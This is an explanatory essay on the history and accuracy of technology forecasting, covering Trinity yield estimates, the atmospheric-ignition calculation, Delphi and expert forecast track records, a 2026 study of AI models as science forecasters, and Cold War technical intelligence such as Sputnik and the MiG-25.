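Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory, reports that plans for the Trinity test assumed a yield between 100 and 10,000 tons. On July 10 the laboratory put the most probable yield at 4,000 tons. The scientists also ran a betting pool on the yield, and James Conant, a senior science adviser to the project, recorded some of their guesses the day after the test in the National Security Archive's *Notes on the “Trinity” Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range*. The chemist George Kistiakowsky recalled his own bet in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, and Science Musings (1992) repeats other guesses from a history by Richard Rhodes.

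| Forecast or measurement | Tons of TNT |
|---|---|
| Edward Teller, physicist | 45,000 |
| Isidor Rabi, consultant to the project | 18,000 |
| Hans Bethe, head of the theory division | 8,000 |
| James Conant, who did not enter the pool | 4,400 |
| The laboratory's most probable yield | 4,000 |
| George Kistiakowsky | About 1,000 |
| Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director | 200 or 300, depending on the account |
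| "A few pessimists" | 0 |
| Official yield, 1945 | 18,600 |
| Official yield, 1963 | 21,000 |
| Los Alamos re-estimate, 2021 | 24,800 ± 2,000 |

Rabi won the pool, but he reportedly chose 18,000 tons only because others had already taken the low numbers. The laboratory's own estimate was five or six times too low. According to later measurements, the yield slightly exceeded the 20,000 tons that the safety provisions allowed for.

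Most of the guesses were low, probably because people doubted that the device would work properly. Kistiakowsky, whose division made the explosives, was confident of his own part but had "absolutely no confidence" in the physicists' calculations of the yield. The physicists doubted his explosives. Shortly before the test, Bethe reviewed everything they knew and did not know about the bomb, and one listener came away feeling that they knew nothing. Someone who expected either a failure or a very large explosion also could not express that well in a single number.

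Measuring the yield was hard too. Oppenheimer announced 2,100 tons within minutes, then found a conversion error and raised the figure to 7,000. By noon the best estimate was between 10,000 and 15,000. Chemists later worked out what share of the plutonium fuel had fissioned by comparing the fission products in the debris with the leftover plutonium. Their results varied by about 20 percent from sample to sample. *Revising Trinity* (Hutterer, 2022) traces the official figures that followed.

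*A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (Selby, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) gives the most recent Los Alamos figure, a yield of 24,800 tons. The researchers calculated it from thirteen samples of trinitite, the glass that formed when the desert floor melted. The most useful products of the explosion had decayed long ago, but they had left tiny changes in the glass's mix of stable atoms, which the researchers could measure.

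In *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026) estimated a yield of only 9,100 ± 4,500 tons from radioactive caesium in four samples. They note that this is close to the yield from the plutonium core alone. Selby and colleagues had already warned that caesium settles out of a fireball differently from plutonium and gives widely varying results, so Selby's figure looks more reliable for the whole explosion. The difference between the two estimates is small compared with the spread of the forecasts, the highest of which was more than 100 times the lowest nonzero one.

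### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. The explosion could heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei, and the energy from fusion could then heat more air, spreading the reaction through the whole atmosphere. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Oppenheimer travelled to discuss the danger with the physicist Arthur Compton, and the two concluded that they needed more experiments. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely", as he recalls in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller later had Emil Konopinski study the problem in more depth.

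Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a report in 1946, a year after Trinity. Burning can spread only if it produces energy faster than it loses it. Very hot air loses energy mainly as X-rays, which escape because the surrounding air is transparent to them. The three therefore compared two rates at each temperature:

safety factor = rate of energy loss by radiation ÷ rate of energy gain from fusion

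If the factor is above 1, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski and his colleagues made pessimistic assumptions. They based the chance of fusion on the full size of the nuclei and assumed that each fusion released the most energy it could.

Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The safety factor fell to about 1.6 as the temperature rose, according to the report's summary, quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* The three physicists added that only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat the air that much.

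The real safety margin was much wider than a factor of 1.6, because that figure compared the energy losses with a deliberately exaggerated energy gain, at temperatures that the bombs of the time could not reach. In the 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge, another American nuclear laboratory, measured the fusion of nitrogen and found it less likely than the report had assumed. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton test in 1961 did not ignite the air.

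The safety factor is a ratio of energies, so it does not give the probability of disaster. In an interview with the writer Pearl Buck, Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* questions how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. The real risk was mostly that the physicists had overlooked something. They acknowledged a "distant probability" that burning might spread in a more complicated way, and recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

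The calculation of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere left out at least one reaction. Neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon, and by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled its proportion in the atmosphere. The omission did not affect the conclusion. The same group also misjudged a related question in 1942, when they thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, which turned out to be very difficult. They were right about nitrogen partly because their margin was large enough to allow for mistakes.

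The flash at the Trinity test was so much brighter and longer than Conant expected that he first thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

### Castle Bravo and the missing reaction

In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the United States set off a thermonuclear bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusion. Los Alamos had predicted a yield of five megatons, but the bomb released fifteen and became the most powerful the country ever exploded. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article on whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth, traces the error to the laboratory's model, which left out the reaction of one fuel component that the scientists had treated as inert.

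The forecasts for Trinity and Castle Bravo were both several times too low, but for different reasons. Before Trinity, the scientists knew they were unsure of one input to their model, the share of the fuel that would fission. Their guesses therefore varied, and the range included the true yield. The Castle Bravo model wrongly left out a reaction. Trying different values for the other inputs could not reveal this error, and measuring them more precisely would only have made the scientists more confident in the wrong answer.

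*The Black Hole Case* takes the Castle Bravo example from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, who use it to illustrate incomplete modelling. The problem is most serious when a calculation gives a very small chance of disaster. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is seriously flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is, the risk from a flawed argument is one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk. Making the one-in-a-billion figure more precise would then be pointless, and it would be more useful to look for flaws in the argument.

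Independent data can reveal an incorrect constant, as James Chadwick showed with the critical mass. Pessimistic assumptions, like those about nitrogen, protect a forecast against errors in the processes it includes. Neither method reliably finds a process that everyone has left out, such as the reaction missing from the Castle Bravo forecast, which the test revealed.

### What physics could not predict

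Physicists can calculate a weapon's yield and, with further work, estimate the blast and heat at a given distance. But these calculations do not cover how many bombs a country will build, whether its leaders will use them or how an enemy will respond.

Frisch and Peierls wrote that they did not feel "competent to discuss the strategic value" of their bomb, but they offered several conclusions about it. They suggested answering one bomb with the threat of another, an early version of nuclear deterrence. They also thought the number of civilian deaths might make the weapon unsuitable for Britain to use, though five years later its ally the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

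The Frisch–Peierls memorandum urged haste because Germany might already be at work on a bomb. The fear was reasonable because the relevant physics was public, but checking it required intelligence rather than calculation. Western governments later had to rely on intelligence too when they estimated when the Soviet Union would have its first bomb.

Even a correct physical forecast may not influence the people who need it. The 1940 memorandum warned that wind would spread deadly contamination. Yet General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, recalled that a Los Alamos physicist first raised fallout as a serious problem only six months before Trinity.

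In a single sentence in 1941, the MAUD Committee predicted both the atomic bomb's performance and its effect. It was right that the bomb was practicable. But it also predicted "decisive results in the war" when Britain was fighting Germany, which surrendered two months before the first bomb test.

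## Asking experts what will exist in twenty years

For most new technologies, planners have no equation like the ones physicists had for the atomic bomb, and often no long record of measurements to extend, but they can still ask experts. Experts can consider things a fitted curve leaves out, such as a promising laboratory result or an upcoming budget cut. But they may also defer to a famous colleague or favour their own line of research, and nobody can fully check a twenty-year forecast until twenty years have passed.

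### The Delphi method

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation created to assist the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s to improve on ordinary expert panels. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes it as a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback between them. It usually works like this:

1. An organiser asks each expert separately for an estimate, such as the year in which an aircraft will first carry a laser that can shoot down another aircraft. The experts do not learn who gave which answer.
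2. The organiser sends everyone the median answer and the spread, along with the reasons that the experts with the most extreme answers gave.
3. The experts answer again, and may keep or change their estimates.
4. The organiser repeats the process until the answers stop moving much, then reports the final median as the forecast and the remaining spread as a sign of disagreement.

Seven engineers asked to forecast a date might first answer 2030, 2032, 2035, 2036, 2040, 2045 and 2070, which gives a median of 2036. The engineer who said 2070 explains that no aircraft can yet carry a large enough power supply. Some of the others had not thought of this, and in the second round the seven answer 2033, 2035, 2038, 2040, 2042, 2045 and 2060. The median moves to 2040 because some of them learned a relevant fact. But the answers would also have converged if the dissenter had given in to the majority,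 so agreement alone does not make the forecast more accurate.

Anonymity makes it easier for a junior engineer to contradict a senior one. There is also some evidence that averaging experts' separate estimates gives markedly better forecasts than asking a group to reach a judgement together, a finding by the forecasting researcher J. S. Armstrong that Mullins (2018) cites in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*.

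Few researchers have checked Delphi forecasts decades later, and their results differ widely. In a 1981 exercise, forecasters predicted that nine possible developments in mental health care would happen and that nine others would not. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that 13 of the 18 predictions, or 72 percent, had proved right by 2011. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty. Mullins checked 61 forecasts from RAND's 1964 Delphi study, by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, and counted only about one in six as a success. The results differ partly because the two studies defined success differently.

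### Eighty-one forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti's study gives the most favourable result for long-range military forecasts. Kott, then chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, and Perconti, then its director, searched publications from 1990 to 2000 for descriptions of military technology in 2020. They chose five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of an Army study project, and an adventure novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer. The study therefore tests informed opinion in general rather than the Delphi method.

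They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval or air technology, and claims too vague or too secret to judge. After they merged similar claims, 81 statements remained. One was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets, and another was that a vehicle would run on hydrogen fuel cells.

A statement counted as entirely true if public sources showed that at least one of these things had happened by 2020, in any technologically developed country:

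- A complete system had passed its tests, which is level 8 on the readiness scale.
- A company was offering the system for sale.
- Someone was using the system in operations, even experimentally.

Kott and Perconti could count a forecast as true before the weapon's first use. They did not require proof in real operations, because whether a weapon is used there depends on politics as well as engineering.

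The ten assessors were senior civilian scientists employed by the US Army, each with a doctorate and 20 to 30 years of experience. They worked independently, could skip statements outside their fields, and scored the rest from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). They made 637 assessments, or about eight per statement. When they disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the assessors who knew the subject best and to clear published evidence.

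The average score was 0.76. Of the 81 statements, 66 (81 percent) scored at least 0.5. Kott and Perconti also judged that 72 (89 percent) had pointed to a line of research that had made significant progress and was still attracting investment. The scores varied a good deal between types of technology:

| Type of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
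| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in direct view | 0.50 |

The first three types, which mainly handle information, averaged 0.87 over 38 statements, while the other four, which mainly have physical effects, averaged 0.65 over 43. Kott and Perconti calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 4 percent of the time, whether or not they counted half-true statements as correct.

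Kott and Perconti (2025), writing for a NATO audience in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, put the accuracy at "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined". They argued that such forecasts can help NATO manage its research. The 76 percent matches the lowest of their three measures from 2018.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored forecasts from experts and quantitative methods. About 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones did. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) examined 100 technical innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 percent of their forecasts in computing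 and communications were correct, compared with 50 percent or less in every other field.

These studies used different tests of success:

| Forecasts | What counted as success | Share or average |
|---|---|---|
| Military technology, made in the 1990s for 2020 | Ready, on sale or in trial use by 2020 | 76% |
| Innovations, made in 1967 for 2000 | Eight judges on average rated it a good prediction that had come true | About 45% |
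| Technology, up to ten years ahead | Happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
| Technology, eleven or more years ahead | Happened close to the predicted year | 14% |

Fye and colleagues' timing rule counted an event as close to the predicted year if it missed by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's length. For a 25-year forecast made in 1995, the technology had to arrive within seven and a half years of 2020, between about mid-2012 and mid-2027. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, it could arrive at any time up to 2020. If it arrived in 2005, the forecast would be right by their rule and wrong by the timing rule.

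Mullins, who worked on both timing studies, gives the extreme example of the RAND experts' 1964 prediction that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had entered service by 1942. The forecast would count as correct if it were judged only on whether the weapon existed by 1984.

The choice of scoring rule could account for much of the difference in scores. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too early as too late. If this was also true of the long-range forecasts, up to about half of the events happened by the predicted year, and a deadline rule could have given a score near 50 percent instead of 14. This fits the finding in their abstract that events experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when.

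The mix of subjects matters less, since the average accuracy would still have been about 67 percent if only a tenth of Kott and Perconti's statements had been about information technology. They also accepted a tested system as fulfilling a forecast even if no army had bought it, and they gave partial credit.

The 14 percent figure is uncertain. Mullins applied the same timing rule to 128 technology forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that 37 percent succeeded. Across all subjects, forecasts more than twenty years ahead did about as well as those ten years ahead. Quantitative trend forecasts succeeded 48 percent of the time and expert forecasts 16 percent, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study, so the difference may only reflect that study's poor results.

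### Why forecasts of information technology did better

Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found that forecasts about computing or information were more accurate than most others. They assessed different forecasts using different scoring rules, which makes this shared finding more convincing than any single accuracy percentage.

Albright suggested that computing and communications had shown steady trends of rising capability and falling cost, which forecasters could already see in 1967. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies tend to have larger yearly shocks, but when a technology improves quickly, a given mistake about cost also causes a much smaller mistake about when it will be ready. Suppose an application needs components ten times cheaper than the forecaster thought. The extra improvement takes about five years at the rate at which transistors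 got cheaper in Farmer and Lafond's data, and about 23 years at the rate for solar panels.

### How far to trust the 76 percent

Kott and Perconti removed the caveats from the original forecasts, including those of O'Hanlon, who had discussed his uncertainties at length. If a source wrote that a technology might exist by 2020 given enough research progress, they recorded a prediction that it would exist. A forecaster who thought a technology had an even chance therefore got full credit if it arrived and none if it did not. The 76 percent figure measures how often the technologies arrived, but it cannot show whether the forecasters had the right amount of confidence.

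Combining sources also put contradictory forecasts on the same list. Peters expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while O'Hanlon expected no such guns on any ground or air platform. Two forecasts about lasers conflicted in a similar way. At most one forecast in each pair could be entirely right, which lowered the maximum score for weapons used against targets in direct view. These contradictions explain little of the wider gap between information and physical technologies, because they involved only four of the 43 statements about physical technologies.

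Some of the other statements were very easy, such as that computers would be widely used on the battlefield and that multispectral sensors, which record several bands of light, would be available. An informed member of the public might have got many of these right in 1995, but nobody tested this at the time.

All ten assessors also worked for the US Army, whose laboratories develop many of these technologies, so they may have shared a generous view of what counts as a working system. Kott and Perconti ran an Army laboratory themselves and had the final say on disputed scores. This objection applies most to the 89 percent figure, which was their own judgement and depends partly on whether governments were still paying for the research. The assessors also had to rely on public evidence, which can understate or exaggerate a technology's progress, so the scores could be wrong in either direction.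 They scored the statements about two years before the 2020 deadline, which could have lowered the scores of technologies that still had time to appear and raised the scores of the few statements that predicted a technology would not be available.

Scoring a list of forecasts also doesn't account for what the list leaves out. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps a far more profound limitation than the others, because a weapon that nobody predicted is the one most likely to surprise an army. In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) did check for omissions when he assessed the "breakthrough technologies" predicted by MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. Only four of them had sales above $10 billion, and he found eight other technologies with large sales that the magazine had not predicted.

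The forecasts also gave little information about performance. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, points out that a prediction of laser-guided tank munitions does not specify their range or how much armour they can penetrate. A planner could know such munitions would exist and still badly misjudge what they could do.

Even a good score for single technologies may be too low for a programme that depends on several. If each of five technologies has a 76 percent chance of being ready, and the chances are independent, the chance that all five will be ready is only about 25 percent. Kott's example is the Future Combat System, a failed US Army programme. He thinks the Army should have predicted in the 1990s that the technology it needed was still decades away.

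### Muehlhauser's critique of track records

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how far to rely on forecasts at least ten years ahead. His *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) examines how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They listed 100 innovations claimed to be very likely by 2000 and wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of those claims. They also listed 25 less likely innovations, with odds that imply at most an 83 percent chance each, so they must have given the main 100 a higher chance. Only about 45 percent of the 100 came true. Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, though he notes that their wording is ambiguous.

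In a later review for Open Philanthropy, he examined the main studies of long-range forecasts, including those by Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti. He found it hard to learn much from any of them, for several reasons:

- Many forecasts are too vague to judge. In 1964 the RAND experts predicted "reliable weather forecasts" without saying how accurate a reliable forecast must be.
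- Some precise forecasts are hard to check, because nobody collected the necessary data or because the available sources disagree.
- Forecasters rarely give probabilities. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50 percent confidence and a bad one for someone who claimed 90.
- Researchers usually have no simple method to compare the experts with, such as a poll or an extended trend, so they cannot tell how hard the questions were.
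- Forecasters have little reason to try hard if nobody plans to check their answers.
- The studies did not assign forecasters to methods at random, so a better score for one method may have another cause.

Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins's study hoping to do better, but Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from it. One of his objections is that the study treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen.

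Muehlhauser considers the psychologist Philip Tetlock's experiments much better designed than the studies he criticizes, because Tetlock asked precise questions and compared the answers with chance. But most questions in Tetlock's later project looked only one to six months ahead. His earlier project included questions up to 25 years ahead, mostly about politics and economics, but few of the longest forecasts had come due when Tetlock published his main results in 2005. Muehlhauser's criticisms mean that the published scores, high or low, are weak evidence about how well experts will do on a new question, but they do not show that experts forecast badly over twenty years.

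### AI models as forecasters of science

AI models are easier to test than a panel of experts because they can answer thousands of precise forecasting questions. In May 2026, Wu, Lu and colleagues published such a test, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into 17,429 questions and then compared six models on advances that became public after each model's training data ended.

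OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the correct technical approach from four options 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. But it scored 49.1 percent on yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen by a given date. Always answering no would have scored 57.0 percent, according to Wu and colleagues.

That baseline reflects how they wrote the questions. The answer was yes for 2,755 questions about real results and no for 3,656 questions about altered versions of those results. The altered versions make up 57.0 percent of the total. They say they averaged the models' scores across the real and altered versions to correct for a tendency to answer yes or no. Always answering no would score 50 percent on an equal average of the two, so GPT-5.4 did about as well as chance.

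One pair of questions concerned a type of drug that acts on opioid receptors. GPT-5.4 rated it unlikely that researchers would show by December 2025 that such drugs strengthen the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without worsening their side effects, but researchers did show this. It then answered yes to an altered version in which the drugs did not strengthen pain relief. Such questions test whether a model can predict the details of a particular paper, which is harder than predicting that better painkillers will exist. GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50 percent on advances from before its training data ended, which suggests that the low score is due partly to the questions and partly to the difficulty of forecasting.

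Wu and colleagues gave people and an older model, GPT-4o, the same background evidence on 100 advances in AI. The people got 73.0 percent of the yes-or-no questions right, and GPT-4o got 52.5 percent. The people answered after many of the events had happened. They were told to skip any they recognised, but some may have remembered more than they realised.

When the models had to predict dates, all six tended to predict advances later than they happened, with median errors from 4 to 26 months. This is partly because every advance in the set had happened by March 2026. A sensible forecaster who allowed for long delays would look too pessimistic on such a set, since it excludes the advances that did take longer.

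A question about a future event avoids this problem. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents that operate computers, was 79.6 percent. Wu and colleagues asked the models when the best score would reach 83 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4 percent in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

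## Estimating a rival's technology from partial evidence

A rival's weapon may already exist when analysts try to forecast it, but the people who know how well it works are trying to keep that secret. Analysts therefore rely on partial evidence, such as scientific papers, test flights, photographs, equipment purchases, intercepted messages and defectors' accounts. Governments call this work technical intelligence.

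### From traces to an estimate

The Defense Science Board's 2008 study calls these traces "innovation signatures". In the framework that John and Stein present, a signature can be a prototype or a published paper, but also a speech or a connection between two researchers. Analysts turn signatures into an estimate in stages:

1. They scan many fields at a coarse level, which the board calls horizon scanning.
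2. They pick out the efforts most likely to become a threat and follow them closely, which it calls technology watch.
3. They combine the signatures into a plausible description of what the rival can do.
4. They add what they know of the rival's aims and constraints, and judge how much the capability matters.
5. They compare possible responses, including ways to make the rival reveal more.

The board's technology panel advised analysts to follow people and institutions, because every field has them. If five specialists in missile guidance leave their universities for the same closed institute and stop publishing, an analyst may suspect a programme before any hardware exists. The panel expected most surprises to come from small, secretive groups, such as the makers of roadside bombs in Iraq, but these groups leave the fewest traces. The panel hoped that software could find weak signals among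 the more than 600,000 scientific articles that appeared each year, but noted that it was still uncertain whether forecasts from such scanning were valid.

American efforts to follow Soviet missiles in the 1940s and 1950s show how analysts combined different kinds of evidence. David (2020), in *Starting to Crack a Hard Target*, reconstructs them from declassified records:

| Source | What analysts learned | What they still lacked |
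|---|---|---|
| German engineers returning from the Soviet Union | Names of Soviet scientists, and the location and purpose of several sites | Any details of missiles the Germans had not worked on |
| Intercepted radio traffic | Flight tests at the Kapustin Yar range from 1953, and construction at two new sites from 1955 | Whether a coming launch was a missile or a satellite |
| A radar in Turkey, from 1955 | The path and range of missiles from Kapustin Yar | Launches from the new site at Tyuratam |
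| Photographs from the U-2 spy plane, from 1957 | The layout of the launch sites | Regular coverage, until satellites provided it from 1960 |

The engineers were the only source until the early 1950s, but they had worked only on missiles that never entered service. The Soviet Union kept them out of a separate missile programme. An early report, apparently by a joint American and British team, estimated that the Soviet Union might be making 700 improved V-2 rockets a month by the end of 1952. A later national estimate found no positive information that any missile was in series production.

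Technical sources allowed more direct inferences. In May 1957 the radar in Turkey tracked two vehicles whose first stages fell about 50 nautical miles from the launch site, while Soviet radars much farther along the range kept tracking something else. Analysts concluded that these were two-stage vehicles, probably for testing parts of an intercontinental missile or a satellite launcher. When the Soviet Union launched its second satellite that November, analysts used the Soviet Union's own figure for the satellite's weight to calculate that the same propulsion could send a 2,000-pound warhead 5,500 nautical miles.

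The United States had nothing in place to track launches from Tyuratam. It learned of the first intercontinental missile test, on August 21, 1957, when a Soviet news agency reported it five days later, and of the second from a remark by the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to a French politician.

### Sputnik

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It had said two years earlier that it would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. It had also published the radio frequencies of the satellite's signal. John and Stein write that Americans expected a Soviet satellite but assumed their own would be first. They blame mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that a rival shares one's own priorities. The United States gave its satellite a low priority and assumed the Soviet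 Union did the same, but the Soviet Union cared so much about launching on time that it settled for a smaller, simpler satellite.

Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, a 2017 article in the journal of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), argue that the launch surprised the public and the press but not the government. They cite a series of dated estimates:

| Date | Judgement by the CIA or the wider intelligence community |
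|---|---|
| December 1955 | The Soviet Union could launch a simple satellite by 1958 |
| January 1956 | It could do so in late 1956 or early 1957 if it put prestige first and spared no cost |
| October 1956 | It could do so in early 1957 and would make a major effort to be first |
| March 1957 | It could do so in 1957 and would probably make a major effort to be first |
| July 1957 | The evidence was too thin to give a probability for any launch date |

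These analysts avoided mirror-imaging, since they expected the Soviet Union to try hard to be first. CIA officials had warned since 1954 that the first launch would bring prestige, but President Eisenhower did not see it as a race. He approved Vanguard, a scientific project whose rocket still needed two new stages, over an Army proposal that could have been ready about a year earlier. He wrongly thought that a Soviet launch would matter little. Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017) quotes the historian Vince Houghton, who suggests that Eisenhower's grasp of the bigger picture may have blinded him to the public reaction.

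David's account appears on a page whose introduction lists Sputnik among the breakthroughs American intelligence missed. Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "warning". Strategic warning is notice that an event is likely within some period, and tactical warning is notice of when it will happen. Eisenhower had strategic warning of Sputnik but not tactical warning. In July 1957 the CIA received a report that a Soviet scientist expected a launch "this September or October". On September 30 it published another, in which a Soviet scientist claimed the satellite was still undergoing tests.

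Most of the estimates also concerned when the Soviet Union *could* launch a satellite, which is a safer claim than when it *would*. The lack of a launch in early 1957 therefore did not prove the January or October 1956 estimate wrong. CIA reviewers acknowledged this distinction in 1958, writing that the agency had been proud of its success, "yet we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite".

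### The Soviet biological programme

In 1969 President Nixon ended American research on offensive biological weapons. He had a large nuclear arsenal, and the effects of biological weapons on a particular target were hard to predict. An international treaty banned the weapons in 1972. John and Stein report that the United States expected the Soviet Union to give up biological weapons too, since it also had nuclear weapons and no longer faced an American biological programme.

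According to John and Stein, the Soviet Union took the announcement to mean that the American programme had gone secret, perhaps after a breakthrough, and expanded its own. They cite no Soviet document for this reasoning, so it is plausible but not established. Their claim that the Soviet programme expanded is better supported. An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 raised suspicions in the West, and the scale of the Soviet programme became clearer during the 1980s and early 1990s.

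Both sides had to interpret an absence of evidence, which is hard to do well. The effect of a new piece of evidence on the odds that a programme exists is:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the programme exists) ÷ P(evidence if it does not)

Suppose a Soviet analyst thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the Americans have kept a secret programme, which is odds of 4 to 1. He is certain to see no activity if they have stopped, and has a 90 percent chance of seeing none if they are hiding a programme well. After seeing none, his odds are 4 × 0.9 ÷ 1, or 3.6 to 1, which is a 78 percent chance. A colleague who began at 20 percent would end at about 18 percent. Seeing no activity hardly changes either estimate, so each analyst's conclusion depends almost entirely on what he believed beforehand.

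Equipment purchases gave American analysts little help in detecting a Soviet weapons programme. The Soviet Union's allies made the necessary production equipment, so the Soviets did not have to buy Western technology. An unexplained anthrax outbreak is much more informative than such purchases, because it is far more likely if a weapons programme exists.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that this was at least five years earlier than intelligence estimates had anticipated, citing a July 1948 memorandum to the president from CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter. But the memorandum gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, about four years after the actual test. It gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date, which was also after the test.

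American officials knew that a Soviet atomic bomb was physically possible because they had built one, but they misjudged how fast the Soviets would work. Ryan and Keeley attribute the early Soviet test partly to spies who had stolen secrets from Los Alamos. Stolen designs let a country skip some of the experiments that take time and leave traces. If a rival is copying, an estimate based only on its own scientists and factories will therefore predict too late a date.

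### The V-2 and the MiG-25

British scientists argued in 1943 over whether Germany was building a long-range rocket. They had agents' reports and aerial photographs of the test site at Peenemünde. The leading sceptic was Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser. The sceptics assumed that the rocket would burn solid fuel, as British rockets did, and would therefore have to be implausibly large to reach London. Some who believed in the rocket also expected it to be huge, with a warhead of several tons. The V-2 in fact burned alcohol and liquid oxygen, weighed about 13 tons and carried a warhead of about one ton. The calculations had left out liquid fuel, much as those for the Castle Bravo test left out an important reaction, and the error led some people to doubt a real weapon and others to exaggerate it.

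Western analysts overestimated the MiG-25, a Soviet fighter, partly because of its very large wings. How tightly an aircraft can turn depends partly on its wing loading, which is its weight divided by its wing area. Analysts could measure the wings in photographs but could not weigh the aircraft. They assumed it was built from light materials and feared an agile fighter. In September 1976 the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko defected to Japan in a MiG-25, and American specialists examined it. Much of the aircraft was steel, and it needed large wings because it was heavy. It was very fast in a straight line but turned poorly.

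More photographs would not have corrected the mistaken estimate of the MiG-25's weight. To find such a mistake before they can examine the aircraft itself, analysts have to list the quantities they assumed rather than measured, and work out how the estimate would change if those assumptions were wrong.

### Known and surprising surprises

In the main volume of their report, John and Stein divide surprises into two kinds. In a "known" surprise, the evidence is clear and the possible harm is catastrophic, but the country has not prepared adequately. Their examples are attacks on computer networks, attacks on satellites and nuclear attack. A "surprising" surprise is one that someone might have anticipated, but that was hidden among hundreds or thousands of other possibilities.

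For both kinds, John and Stein blame the choice of which warnings to act on, since reviews after a surprise almost always find that someone had warned of it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Creating Capability Surprise* (2009), a briefing that draws on the board's work, lists nine reasons why surprises happened, none of which is that nobody had thought of the event. The reasons include believing that the rival was not capable enough or that the weapon was still years away.

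This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviews cover only warnings that came true. Suppose officials receive 2,000 warnings in a decade and ten come true. Reviewers of those ten events will find a warning for each, but an official who had acted on every warning would also have prepared for 1,990 events that never happened. To show that officials chose badly, a reviewer would also have to examine the warnings they rightly ignored and check whether the ten had looked any different at the time.

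John and Stein recognise that the country cannot pursue every possibility. They propose a permanent office that would narrow the list to the most worrying few, then study and perhaps build prototypes of what the rival might have. It would compare the results with American capabilities, weigh the options and present senior leaders with a decision. The technology panel imagined a staff of 100 to 200. It took the idea for the office partly from companies and agencies that seemed to handle surprise well, but did not test whether such an office would choose better. The problem remained a decade later, when the Defense Science Board (2019) took a "quick look" at technical capabilities that might not be getting enough attention.

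### Handel's rule and the Hoover proposals

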